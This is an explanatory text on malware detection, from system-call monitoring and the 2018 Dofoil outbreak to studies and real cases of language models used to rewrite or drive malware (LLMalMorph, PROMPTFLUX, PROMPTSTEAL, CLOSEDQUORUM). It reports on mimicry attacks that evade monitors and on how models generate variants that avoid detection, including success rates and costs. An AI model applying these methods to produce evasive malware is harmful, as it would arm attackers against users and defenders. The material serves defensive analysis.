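
### Judging a file nobody has seen before

Heuristic detection looks for general signs that a program is malicious. For instance, in the Dofoil outbreak described below, a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency had the name of a genuine Windows component but ran from the wrong folder. A rule that flags this combination works however often the attacker repacks the file. Flagging all packed programs would be much less useful, because many legitimate programs are packed too.

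File reputation is based on how many machines have a file, when it first appeared and who signed it. A digital signature here is a cryptographic mark that identifies the publisher, unrelated to the byte patterns scanners search for. Repacking works against the attacker because it makes every copy new and rare, whereas a popular program has a long record on millions of machines. If 6,000 people download a program in an hour and it changes every minute, each version reaches only about 100 machines. But the first release from a small software company is also new and rare, so a cautious reputation system will obstruct some honest developers.

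A learned classifier combines many weak signs. Its makers train it on files already labelled malicious or harmless, and it learns how much weight to give each feature. Suppose that one new file in 1,000 is malicious, and that three features are respectively 5, 20 and 50 times as common in malicious files as in harmless ones. If the features are independent, a file with all three has odds of

(1/999) × 5 × 20 × 50 ≈ 5 to 1

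of being malicious, a probability of about 83%. In practice features overlap. Packed files may be unsigned more often than others, for example, and a classifier that ignored this would be overconfident.

These methods can all classify a file before it runs. An attacker who can get copies of the defender's tools can test new versions of the malware against them in private. The program's behaviour on the victim's machine is harder to disguise, because the attacker usually wants it to do something specific.

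### From system calls to endpoint products

One influential line of work on behavioural detection began by studying legitimate programs. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) compared this approach to the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. They monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system (to open a file, for example), because a program that makes none can do little damage to the rest of the machine.

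Their method records which calls follow which within a short distance. Take a toy program that normally makes five calls:

`open, read, read, write, close`

With a distance of up to two places, the monitor learns these pairs:

| Call | Next call | Call after that |
|---|---|---|
| open | read | read |
| read | read or write | write or close |
| write | close | |

Now suppose that the program one day makes the calls `open, read, connect, write, close`. The monitor has never recorded "connect" after "read" or before "write". It also has no record of "connect" two places after "open" or two places before "close". That makes four mismatches. For a sequence of L calls and a maximum distance of k, the number of pairs to check is

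k × (L − (k + 1)/2),

which here is 2 × (5 − 1.5) = 7. The mismatch rate is therefore 4/7, or 57%. A single unfamiliar call disturbs several pairs at once, so the signal is stronger than the size of the change would suggest.

Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a large program that delivers email. They built its profile from 112 varied messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different entries. Almost all of these appeared within the first 3,000 calls. The researchers then recorded sendmail during attacks and errors, using sequences of six calls:

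| Event | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Attack that added text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Four runs of a buffer-overflow attack | 1.5–4.2% |
| Attack through an outdated mail alias | 0.3% |
| Two attacks that failed | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Harmless forwarding loop between two mailboxes | 1.8% |

All of the attacks left a trace, though the monitor had no signature for any of them. But a forwarding loop, which is an innocent mistake, scored six times as high as the alias attack, so a threshold low enough to catch every attack would also raise an alarm over the loop. An administrator might welcome that warning but would not want the system to shut down the mail server because of it. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold, and they expected to miss intruders who logged in with someone else's password.

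The researchers later built pH, an extension to the Linux operating system that slows a program down when its system calls look abnormal. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji explain in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (2008) that an isolated anomaly causes a delay too short to notice, while a cluster makes the delay grow exponentially. If the delay started at a hundredth of a second and doubled with each anomaly, it would reach about 10 seconds after 10 doublings and nearly three hours after 20. In real attacks, the delays often reached hours or days, by which time many network connections had closed by themselves.

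Sana Security turned system-call monitoring into a commercial product for servers. Virus Bulletin's *AVG acquires Sana Security* (2009) reports that the antivirus company AVG bought the firm in January 2009. AVG planned to add Sana's technology to its security suite. Computerworld's *AVG acquires behavioural detection security company* describes behavioural detection as a supplement to signatures, at a time when analysts were struggling to write signatures fast enough.

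The approach had to change for ordinary computers. Sendmail runs every day, so a monitor can learn what is normal for it, but a newly downloaded file has no past behaviour to compare with. Endpoint products, which protect individual computers, therefore also look for actions that are suspicious in any unfamiliar program, such as replacing the code of another running program. They can combine these observations with classifiers on the vendor's servers.

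### Dofoil, March 2018

Microsoft published a detailed account of how its antivirus program, Windows Defender, responded to an outbreak of Dofoil on 6 March 2018. Dofoil is a Trojan horse that downloads other malware, in this case a program that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency for the attackers. The variants were new. A follow-up by Microsoft traced the outbreak to a poisoned update for MediaGet, a file-sharing program. Together, the two accounts give this timeline:

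| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-February | The attackers start replacing MediaGet with a version that contains a hidden way in |
| 1 March | They begin using it to distribute Dofoil |
| 6 March, just before noon Pacific time | Defender's behaviour monitoring flags the way Dofoil makes itself permanent and alerts Microsoft's cloud service |
| Within milliseconds | Classifiers that use only information about the file begin blocking it |
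| Seconds to minutes later | Classifiers that examine the file itself, or run it in isolation, confirm the verdict |
| Within minutes | A separate system warns staff of a possible outbreak |
| Within 15 minutes of identifying the outbreak | Microsoft sends new protections directly to customers' machines |
| Next 12 hours | Microsoft records more than 400,000 instances, 73% of them in Russia |

Defender blocked more than 80,000 instances in the first wave. An instance is a single encounter with the malware, and one machine can produce several, so neither number is a count of computers. The follow-up says only that the campaign tried to infect "hundreds of thousands".

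The attackers could not easily have avoided the behaviour that exposed Dofoil. A mining program earns money only while it runs, so it has to survive a restart. Dofoil copied itself to a new location and changed a Windows setting so that the copy would start automatically. Repacking the file would have changed its hash, but the malware would still have had to survive restarts. The attackers could have looked for a less conspicuous way to do this, but any such method has to leave something on the machine.

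Microsoft's figures show that the response was fast, but not how complete it was. The company says its classifiers blocked "most" instances at first sight, but does not say how many got through. The altered MediaGet had been reaching machines for almost three weeks before the alarm. It was 98% similar to the genuine program, and the update that installed it carried a valid digital signature from an unrelated software company. SecurityWeek noted at the time that Microsoft's first account did not explain how the computers had become infected.

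Windows 10 S contained Dofoil without having to detect it. This restricted edition of Windows runs only programs from Microsoft's own store, so it would not run Dofoil in any form. The restriction also blocked every legitimate program that the store did not offer.

Microsoft describes a similar division of labour in its report on Dexphot, a later polymorphic threat. It says that checks before the program ran blocked Dexphot in most cases, and that behaviour-based classifiers handled cases those checks missed. This account, too, comes from the vendor and concerns an outbreak it chose to publicise.

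### Malware that imitates normal behaviour

An attacker who knows what behaviour a monitor accepts as normal can try to stay within it. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this against pH. They started with a published file-server attack that pH detected. With a search program and a few hours' work, they found a modified sequence of system calls that would do similar harm but caused no mismatches with the server's normal profile. Lowering the alarm threshold would therefore not have helped.

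Wagner and Soto acknowledged the limits of their work. They never turned the sequence into a working attack, and they had to change the original attack's actions to make it fit. They studied one attack on one program in one configuration, and they assumed without testing that an attacker could predict the target's profile.

That assumption is open to question. In their 2008 retrospective, Forrest and colleagues report profiles of the same printing program at two universities. Only 29% of the sequences in one profile also appeared in the other, so an imitation tailored to one site might well fail at another. The disguise also added 128 calls to the attack to hide eight, and some flaws don't give an attacker room for that much code.

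Wagner and Soto recommended that monitors also check the details of each call, such as which file a program opens, and whether the call succeeds. Later researchers tried this and detected more attacks, but one such system ran four to ten times more slowly. Sana's product instead tried to stop attackers from inserting code. Forrest and colleagues nevertheless conceded that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade almost any system-call monitor that works alone. Mimicry is therefore a good argument against relying on a single monitor, but monitoring is still useful because attackers must limit what they do to blend in.

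### Acting too late

A behaviour monitor can classify a program only after it starts to act. Dofoil, for example, had at least begun to install itself on the first machines before Defender blocked it. This delay does little harm with a mining program, which must run for days or weeks to be worth the attackers' trouble, but a program that copies a password file may finish in under a second.

Slowing suspicious programs down, as pH does, gains some time. Sharing the alarm can protect everyone except the first few victims if the alarm travels faster than the malware. The Dofoil outbreak averaged about 560 instances a minute, and at that rate some 8,300 would have arrived during the 15 minutes it took to send out new protections. The true number was probably higher, since the outbreak began with a burst. Machines that could immediately consult Microsoft's cloud service did not have to wait for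 the update.

### Why a small error rate produces many false alarms

Malicious programs are rare among all the programs people run, and this makes even an accurate detector unreliable when it raises an alarm. Suppose that a detector examines 10 million programs, of which 100 are malicious. It detects 99% of the malicious programs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will then make

- 100 × 0.99 = 99 correct detections, and
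- 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

The probability that a flagged program is really malicious is 99 / (99 + 10,000), or about 1%. The next table shows what happens if the detector improves:

| Detector | Malicious programs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 0.1% false positives | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100% detection, 0.1% false positives | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
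| 99% detection, 0.001% false positives | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent detectors like the first, which must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |

Requiring a second detector to confirm each alarm changes the result greatly, with only one more malicious program missed, whereas perfect detection barely changes it. The calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both treat new and rare files as suspicious, they will tend to flag the same harmless programs, and the benefit will be smaller.

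This is a good reason to combine different kinds of evidence, as Microsoft did with Dofoil. But a product that waits for every check to agree gives the malware more time to run. Defender's fastest classifiers blocked the files first, and the slower ones confirmed the decision seconds or minutes later. If the slower ones had disagreed and the system had reversed the decision, a harmless program would have been blocked only briefly. Forrest and colleagues make a similar case for pH's delays, arguing that a brief pause is tolerable when the alarm might be wrong, but shutting down a machine is not.

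### What signatures are still for

A hash match takes very little computing time, almost never produces a false alarm, even across 10 million programs, and identifies the exact file. In the Dofoil outbreak, the first blocks appeared under general names assigned by the classifiers. Microsoft's staff later replaced these with malware family names, which help an administrator look up what the malware does and what else it may have installed. Customers' machines also downloaded ordinary definition packages, which deliver new signatures to antivirus programs.

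Signatures can also find malware while it is inactive. The altered MediaGet waited an hour after starting before contacting the attackers' servers, and their reply could extend the wait, for example by another two hours. During that time a behaviour monitor had little to observe. Microsoft published the hashes of the altered files, which other organisations could use to search their own machines for those exact copies.

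## Language models as mutation engines: the claims of 2023 and the measurements since

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, including a great deal of computer code, and can write programs from a description in ordinary language. Two requests for the same program often produce different code. An attacker could therefore use a model as a mutation engine instead of writing one by hand, as the programmers behind Zmist and Simile did.

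Hand-written engines swap instructions for equivalent ones, so the new program does the same thing as the old one. A program rewritten by a language model may crash or do something else, so an attacker has to test every variant. A fair assessment must count how many variants still work, as well as measure how different they look.

### Two demonstrations from early 2023

*Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware* (Shimony and Tsarfati, 2023) claimed that ChatGPT could easily produce polymorphic malware that evades security products. Shimony and Tsarfati worked for the security company CyberArk and wrote the paper less than two months after ChatGPT's release. They used ChatGPT to write typical parts of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. When they asked for a new version of one part, they got code that did the same job with different Windows functions.

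Shimony and Tsarfati also sketched a design for a complete program that would reach the victim's machine without any malicious code, request each malicious part from ChatGPT when needed, and run it. Before using a new encryption routine, the program would encrypt a test file and send it to the attacker's server, which would check that the file could be recovered. They called this design polymorphic, but it is closer to metamorphic because it has no constant body.

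Their post reports no test against any security product. ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT* nevertheless repeated the claim that "most anti-malware products" would miss the resulting malware. The claim is plausible for signatures that match the code ChatGPT supplies. But the program that requests the code must already be on the machine, and it would be the same in every copy unless the attacker varied it too.

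On 7 March, HYAS (2023), another security company, announced BlackMamba, a working demonstration of a keylogger, a program that records what a person types. A harmless-looking program contacted OpenAI's service, received newly written keylogging code and ran it in memory. The attacker needed no server to deliver the code. Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) reported that the attack could evade modern endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor behaviour on individual computers.

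That report rested on a test against one EDR product, which HYAS did not name. Field Effect's *The Brass Tacks of AI and Cybersecurity* asks whether the product was fully licensed, up to date and set to its full capabilities, and whether HYAS had also tried an ordinary hand-written keylogger. The last question matters most because, if the product would have missed the hand-written version too, rewriting the code made no difference.

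Field Effect argues that there are a limited number of ways to record keystrokes, and that each leaves signs while it runs, however the attacker writes the surrounding code. On this view, BlackMamba evades little beyond static scanning. Field Effect concedes that detecting malware by its techniques is hard, because legitimate software sometimes uses the same ones.

SentinelOne's *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* adds that attackers had long hidden their traffic among requests to reputable services such as Dropbox and kept malicious code in memory. In a video, SentinelOne showed its own product stopping a similar keylogger. But its staff had obtained the code from ChatGPT beforehand and packaged it as an ordinary program, so the demonstration did not test code that arrives while the program is running. Both critics sell security products, as did the companies they were criticising.

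The two demonstrations showed that a language model could write and vary malicious code, and that a program could fetch and run that code. Real malware such as PROMPTFLUX later did the same. Neither demonstration measured how much the variants differed or how much harder they were to detect.

### LLMalMorph: rewriting existing malware

In *LLMalMorph*, Akil, Li and colleagues (2025) measured changes in detection for ten Windows malware programs written in C or C++, ranging from a 230-line virus to a ransomware component of about 8,000 lines. They used Codestral, an open-weight model with 22 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), running on a single graphics card.

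The process has four steps:

1. A tool extracts one function, a self-contained piece of the program, together with the declarations it depends on.
2. The model rewrites the function according to one of six general instructions, such as making it more efficient or splitting it into smaller pieces.
3. The tool puts the new function back into the program, and a person fixes any errors that prevent the program from compiling.
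4. The compiled program becomes one variant, and the process moves on to the next function, keeping the earlier changes.

This produced 618 variants. The researchers submitted each to VirusTotal, which scans a file with many antivirus engines, and 449 of the variants (73%) triggered fewer engines than the original had. They then checked how many of these less-detected variants still worked. The table gives the seven programs for which they report an average detection rate:

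| Program | Engines that flagged the original | Engines that flagged the variants, on average | Less-detected variants that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72.0% | 40.7% | 75% |
| RansomWar | 65.7% | 50.3% | 56% |
| HiddenVNC | 76.5% | 64.7% | 75% |
| Dexter | 83.0% | 72.2% | 67% |
| Fungus | 73.6% | 63.2% | 31% |
| Conti | 65.3% | 63.7% | 20% |
| Babuk | 71.8% | 70.3% | 30% |

Only Exeinfector, the 230-line virus, fell below half. Smaller reductions still matter to someone who relies on one product. The chance that a randomly chosen engine would miss Dexter rose from 17% to about 28%. But the engines relied mainly on signatures and other static methods, so the figures do not show whether an installed product would have stopped the variants once they ran.

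The researchers tested indirectly whether a variant worked. They recorded the original program's calls to Windows and required the variant to make at least 96% of them in the same order. This test could reject a variant that did the same job through different Windows functions, even though that was one of the six kinds of change they requested. It could also accept a variant that made the right calls but encrypted files incorrectly.

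The language model had only a small advantage over an older technique. Akil and colleagues compared their results on four programs with those of Malguise, a tool that alters compiled malware by automated search. On VirusTotal, the language model's variants had average detection rates 2 to 6 percentage points lower than Malguise's for three programs and about 2 points higher for the fourth. Malguise had produced only one variant of each program, and its search was designed to evade a particular machine-learning classifier rather than antivirus engines.

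Akil and colleagues tested their own variants on the same classifier, which had flagged only four of the ten original programs. One kind of rewriting let 91% of Babuk's variants evade the classifier, but in 15 of the 24 combinations of program and instruction, no variant did.

The human repairs took 13.67 hours in total, or about 80 seconds per variant. That is little work for someone who already has the malware's source code and knows the language, but more than Simile's engine required once its author had finished it. The repairs averaged 1.56 minutes for each less-detected variant. Only one in five of Conti's still worked, so at that rate a working one would take about eight minutes of repairs, plus the time to find out which ones worked.

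### Two hundred working programs from one description

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, removed the human repairs and measured the variation itself. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, to write a program that steals files. The program had four parts, each in its own file: one finds files of a given type, one encrypts them, one sends them to a server, and one runs the other three in order. All four were in Lua, a scripting language, so the text the model wrote was the finished program.

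The model wrote the first three parts and tests for them, and code that failed went back to it for correction. An ordinary script then ran the complete program on decoy files in isolation and checked that each file arrived and could be decrypted. Hortea and colleagues repeated this until they had 200 working programs. For the first 100, they gave the model only a description of the task. For the other 100, they added a summary of the designs it had already used and an instruction to differ from them.

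They compared the programs by tree edit distance. A program can be drawn as a tree in which each operation stands above the things it operates on. Here are the trees of three toy programs, which print 2 + 3, 2 × 3 and (2 + 3) × 4:

```
print        print        print
  +            *            *
    2            2            +
    3            3              2
                                3
                              4
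```

The tree edit distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings that turns one tree into another. Changing `+` to `*` turns the first tree into the second, so their distance is 1. Inserting `*` and `4` turns the first tree into the third, for a distance of 2. Hortea and colleagues divided each distance by the number of nodes in the larger tree, which gives 1/4 = 0.25 for the first pair and 2/6 = 0.33 for the second. The measure reflects only form, so the first two programs count as close even though they print different numbers.

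They also estimated differences in meaning with UniXcoder, a model that turns code into a list of numbers, with similar lists for code that does similar things. With 100 programs in each group there are 4,950 pairs to compare, and the averages were:

| Part | Structure, no instruction to differ | Structure, with instruction | Meaning, no instruction to differ | Meaning, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
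| Finding files | 0.347 | 0.376 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Encrypting | 0.379 | 0.432 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Sending | 0.241 | 0.257 | 0.171 | 0.099 |
| Running the parts | 0.085 | 0.384 | 0.025 | 0.144 |

The instruction increased variation in the first three parts only slightly. The fourth part was nearly the same every time without the instruction, which more than quadrupled its average distance. Some of the resulting scripts processed the files in an order taken from an obscure number sequence.

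The encryption part changed more than the averages suggest. Without the instruction, 89 of the 100 versions used the same general design. With it, every version had its own design, and even the two most similar were 0.26 apart.

### Grouping the variants into families

Analysts often sort new malware by grouping similar samples, so Hortea and colleagues tested whether a standard clustering method, DBSCAN, would group the variants. DBSCAN forms a group wherever enough samples lie within a set radius of one another and labels the rest as noise. Using structural distance on the variants written under the instruction, it labelled 93% of the file-finding parts, 88% of the encryption parts and 90% of the scripts that run the parts as noise. It labelled only 2% of the sending parts as noise, because nearly all of them fell into two groups that used different network protocols.

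Without the instruction, 81% of the sending parts were noise. The lower share with the instruction may be due to a wider radius rather than greater similarity between the parts. The researchers' program chose the radius separately for each case, using 0.05 without the instruction and 0.35 with it, and a wider radius leaves fewer samples out. The result for the scripts that run the parts is more convincing, because their noise rose from 0% to 90% even though the radius also grew.

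When DBSCAN grouped the variants by meaning instead of structure, it put those written under the instruction into a single group for three of the four parts. Hortea and colleagues see this as a risk for defenders, because a tool that compares meaning cannot tell the variants apart. But a defender who wants to block all of them does not need to tell them apart, and a single compact group would help if harmless programs fell outside it. The study included no harmless programs, so it cannot show whether they would.

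### What a variant costs

Each program needed at least seven calls to the model, four to write the parts and three to write tests. The average was 7.5 calls without the instruction and 7.9 with it, so demanding novelty caused few extra failures. It required about five times as much text, mostly because the summary of earlier designs kept growing. Hortea and colleagues put the cost per working program at $0.41 without the instruction and $0.73 with it, assuming a discount for text the model had already processed. At list prices, the figures were $0.44 and $1.16. These costs cover only the calls that wrote the program, so the tests would add to them.

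A variant from a language model costs about a dollar, which is little compared with months of work on a hand-written engine, but the attacker pays it again for every variant. At $0.73 each, matching the Storm Worm's rate of one new variant a minute would cost about $1,050 a day. Storm's packer produced variants at that rate for minimal cost, but each file still unpacked to the same program. The language model's variants have no common body to unpack, and because the attacker generates them before deployment, the victim's machine never contacts the model.

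### The code that every variant shared

Hortea and colleagues next searched for signatures. They divided each part into tokens, such as names, numbers and punctuation marks, and listed every run of one to ten tokens. They discarded runs made up entirely of Lua's own vocabulary, which any Lua program might contain. For the sending part and the script that runs the parts, a single signature matched all 100 variants of each, at every run length. Matching all 100 variants of either of the other two parts took at most three signatures.

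A harmless program in two files shows where these shared runs come from. The main file contains:

```
dofile("greeting.lua")
print(make_greeting("Ada"))
```

The first line of the main file loads the other file, and the second calls a function from it. That function can join two words, look up the greeting in a table or assemble it letter by letter. But the main file will fail unless the other file is called `greeting.lua` and defines a function called `make_greeting`, so a signature for either name matches every version.

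The signatures in the study matched joins of this kind, including file names, the first lines of functions and the order of the program's settings. Hortea and colleagues call the variation "wide but shallow". Every complete program contained all four parts, so one signature for the script that runs them would have detected all 200.

### How far the finding reaches

The joins were the same because the researchers had specified them. Their instructions, which the model followed, set the functions' names and inputs, and even the progress messages that the final script printed, so that their software could test and assemble the parts. The study therefore shows that a fixed specification leaves a usable invariant, but not that a language model would leave one if an attacker specified less.

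Polygraph also relied on strings that every copy of a worm shared, but the worm's author could not remove the strings needed to exploit a flaw in someone else's server. Here the attacker controls the code on both sides of each join. Hortea and colleagues expect the joins to disappear if a model writes the whole program as a single block, but they did not test this.

A single block might still contain patterns typical of the model. Without the instruction to differ, all 100 sending parts used the same network protocol, the same encoding and a ten-second time limit. With it, 92% used a different encoding, but all of those used the same one. Analysts could match such patterns, though a different instruction or a newer model might change them.

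The signatures also had an easier test than those in a commercial scanner. Hortea and colleagues chose them after seeing all 100 variants, whereas an analyst with one captured sample would have to guess which parts would recur. They also did not check the signatures against harmless software. One of the shared lines defines a function called `sync_data` that takes some data and a server's address, and a backup program could easily contain the same line. An analyst could reduce false positives by combining several joins in one rule, but the rule would work only as long as the attacker kept all of them.

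The study covered only static detection of readable scripts. If an attacker encrypted the scripts, a scanner would have to decrypt them before it could detect the joins. All 200 programs searched for files, encrypted them and sent them to a server, and a behaviour monitor might recognise that sequence however the code was written. Backup software does much the same, so a monitor would also need other evidence to tell the two apart. Hortea and colleagues deliberately did not test behavioural detection, so their results are not evidence for or against it.

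### Small models and larger open-weight ones

Anthropic could close an attacker's account, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once an attacker has downloaded it, so it matters whether such models can do the same work. Hortea and colleagues gave the file-finding task to seven open-weight models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The five smallest never produced a working program. The next largest succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, and the largest in 126 of 2,480, or 5.1%. The team concluded that small models were not practical for this purpose and that attackers still needed the most capable ones.

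The largest model's programs had an average structural distance of 0.452, higher than Claude's. Hortea and colleagues attribute this to broken code, including stray sentences and unfinished blocks. Such errors can raise edit distance as much as skilful variation does, but the explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that these 126 programs worked, because a Lua file with an unfinished block won't run.

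The 5.1% also depended heavily on how the researchers had described the task. In October, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on a similar Lua task. With the steps spelled out and examples provided, it reached a "pass@5" of 100%, meaning that a set of five attempts always included at least one success. A success rate of 5.1% per attempt would give

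1 − 0.949^5 ≈ 23%.

The researchers calculated pass@5 from sets of ten attempts. A score of 100% requires at least six successes in each set, because with five or more failures, a sample of five could contain only failures. The success rate per attempt therefore rose from about 5% to at least 60%. But more detailed instructions probably leave less room for variation, so a model that writes working code this way is not necessarily a good mutation engine.

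*From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* considered only small models because malware might carry one and run it unnoticed on the victim's machine. An attacker who generates variants in advance can use a larger one. Codestral, the model used in LLMalMorph, was about 15 times as large as the largest of the small models and still ran on one graphics card.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) tested two open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on writing Lua code for a ransomware prototype. Both produced a working file-listing routine in all 30 runs, a task similar to the one at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had mostly failed. The smaller model's encryption code worked in 8 of 10 runs and the larger model's in 9 of 10. These rates are not directly comparable with 5.1% per attempt because the models had chances to correct failed code,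 but those chances alone probably don't explain such a wide gap.

Success also depends on the programming language. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) reports that, in preliminary tests, open-weight models without extra training were not accurate enough to write working malware in PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows. The paper attributes this to the small amount of PowerShell in the models' training data.

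## Malware that uses language models in real attacks

In June 2025 Google's threat analysts found a script intended to use Gemini, Google's language model, as its mutation engine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, calls the script PROMPTFLUX. HYAS had fetched malicious code from a model two years earlier, but only as a demonstration. PROMPTFLUX's file names, some of which imitate ordinary software installers, suggest that financially motivated criminals were behind it.

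### PROMPTFLUX and hourly rewriting

PROMPTFLUX is a dropper, a program that installs other software, written in the Windows scripting language VBScript. It opens a decoy installer to distract the user and sends Gemini requests for code that antivirus programs will not recognise. One variant requests a rewrite of its entire source code every hour. Each new version has to include the decoy, the key that gives access to Gemini, and the instructions for the next rewrite, because otherwise the process would stop after one generation. The script also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. If all of this worked, PROMPTFLUX would be metamorphic, like Simile, but its rewriting engine would run on Google's computers.

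The version of PROMPTFLUX that Google describes in most detail could not yet rewrite itself, because its author had disabled the function that replaces the script with a new version by commenting it out. The script saved Gemini's replies to a log file and limited the number of requests it sent. Google took the limit and the unfinished features as signs of testing. It knew of no use against real victims and judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a machine or a network. Google disabled the assets behind the script.

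Hourly rewriting would have been fragile even with the function switched on. In the LLMalMorph study a person repaired the programs that the model broke, but nobody repairs a script on a victim's machine. Google's account also mentions no test of a new version before it replaces the old one. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewriting succeeds 95% of the time. The chance that a copy still works after a day is

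0.95^24 ≈ 29%.

If each hourly rewrite has a 99% chance of success, a copy of the malware has a 79% chance of still working after a day and an 18% chance after a week. Errors would therefore gradually clear the malware from infected machines unless it spread faster than it broke. A model that made fewer errors would slow this decline.

Lakhotia and colleagues argued that a metamorphic virus cannot disguise itself beyond what its own engine can analyze. The same limit applies to the script, whose engine is Gemini, so a defender who captures a copy can ask Gemini what it does.

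### Commands and decisions from a model

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine in 2025. Ukraine's computer emergency team calls it LAMEHUG and linked it to a phishing campaign that July, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

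PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator. While the user makes pictures, it contacts Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and requests Windows commands from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It runs the commands without checking them to collect information about the computer and copy documents into a folder, then sends the results to the attackers' server.

The program never rewrites itself, so it is neither polymorphic nor metamorphic. A signature can match every copy until the attackers change the program themselves, and Google saw later samples with added disguise and a different way of communicating. Using the model gives the attackers a narrower advantage by keeping the commands out of the file, where a static scanner could find them.

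The commands a model returns are also likely to vary in wording. If a harmless program requested a command to list the text files in a folder, the model might return `dir *.txt` one day and `Get-ChildItem *.txt` the next. Both list the same files. In PROMPTSTEAL, fixed requests specify which documents to copy and where to put them, so a behaviour monitor can look for that bulk copying however the model phrases the command.

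*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM as a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals usually send such programs orders from a command-and-control server, but CLOSEDQUORUM uses language models to choose its next action, without further orders from a person. It consults up to four commercial models in turn (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini), counts each answer as a vote, and carries out the action with the most votes.

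The models choose from a limited set of actions. If a harmless program takes ten steps and each step is one of five actions, such as showing the time or listing a folder, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences. A monitor that had recorded one sequence would almost never encounter it again, but every sequence draws on the same five actions. The code for those actions also stays in the file, where a signature can match it.

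Nobody has confirmed an attack with CLOSEDQUORUM. Fetterman, of Cisco's threat research group Talos, reconstructed the voting procedure from the program's code. The public build contained placeholders instead of working keys, so Talos could not watch the whole system run. Development builds showed that the author inserted keys when compiling the program, and other traces led to posts about card fraud on criminal forums. In October 2026, Talos reported that it had observed NIK C2, a separate control framework with built-in AI, in the wild.

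### Slopoly's false label

Attackers used Slopoly, a script that IBM's researchers found on a server during a ransomware attack in early 2026. A comment in its code calls it a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client", where C2 stands for command and control. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* (2026) reports that the script is not polymorphic, because it cannot modify its own code while it runs. Slopoly also never contacts a language model, but IBM concluded that one had probably written it, partly because the code has extensive comments and an unused function.

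IBM did not recover the tool that produced Slopoly, but thinks it may give each copy different function names and settings, as malware builders normally do. A pattern with wildcards in place of the names could still match the rest of the code, as with Regswap.

Slopoly's traffic gave defenders another invariant. The script reported to its server every 30 seconds and checked for orders every 50 seconds. In a week that makes

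20,160 + 12,096 = 32,256

messages. The criminals, a group IBM calls Hive0163, nevertheless kept their access to the server for more than a week. A regular signal is useful only if somebody monitors the network for it.

IBM called the script "mediocre at best" and suspected that a less advanced model had generated it. Another IBM team member told IT Brew that the mediocrity was "likely temporary" (*AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says*, 2026). The criminals had already succeeded with simple code, however, and IBM thought AI mainly helped them by saving development time.

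### Prompts, keys and calls to a provider

Unlike older malware, malware that consults a language model while it runs must carry a prompt, which is the text of its request, and a way to reach the model. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, the malware usually also needs an access key, a long string of characters that identifies a paying account. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a free toolkit that searches for such traces in data about malware samples, including text extracted from their files and records of what they did when run in isolation.

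The following rule would find a toy program that requests a new greeting from a model:

```
rule ToyModelCaller
{
    strings:
        $provider = "api.example-model.com"
        $prompt   = "Write a cheerful new greeting for Ada"
    condition:
        $provider and $prompt
}
```

The provider's address alone is poor evidence because every legitimate program that uses the same service also contains it. CAIRN therefore sorts its evidence into three levels. An address or a similar trace shows only that a file is related to AI. Combinations of traces can suggest malicious use, and the most specific combinations identify a known malware family.

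An API key is much more precise, because it is so long and random that an accidental match is practically impossible. PROMPTFLUX also has to keep its key each time it rewrites itself. An attacker can encrypt the key inside the file, but the malware must still send it to the provider in usable form with each request.

| Marker | Who can act on it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Antivirus companies can search files for it, and the provider can search incoming requests | The attacker can encrypt it in the file or word it differently in each copy |
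| Access key | The provider or the key's rightful owner can cancel it | The attacker can use several keys or steal new ones |
| Call to a provider's address | An organisation can block it or allow it only from approved programs | Legitimate programs call the same address |
| Model on the victim's own machine | Endpoint products can look for the model and the software that runs it | Some users install the same things themselves |

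By cancelling one API key, Google could stop every copy of PROMPTFLUX that used it from changing again, without needing a sample from each infected machine. Nobody had this power over earlier mutation engines, because Zmist carried its engine with it and the Storm Worm's engine ran on a server that criminals controlled. The copies of PROMPTFLUX would remain on infected machines, each in its last form, so defenders would still have to find and remove them.

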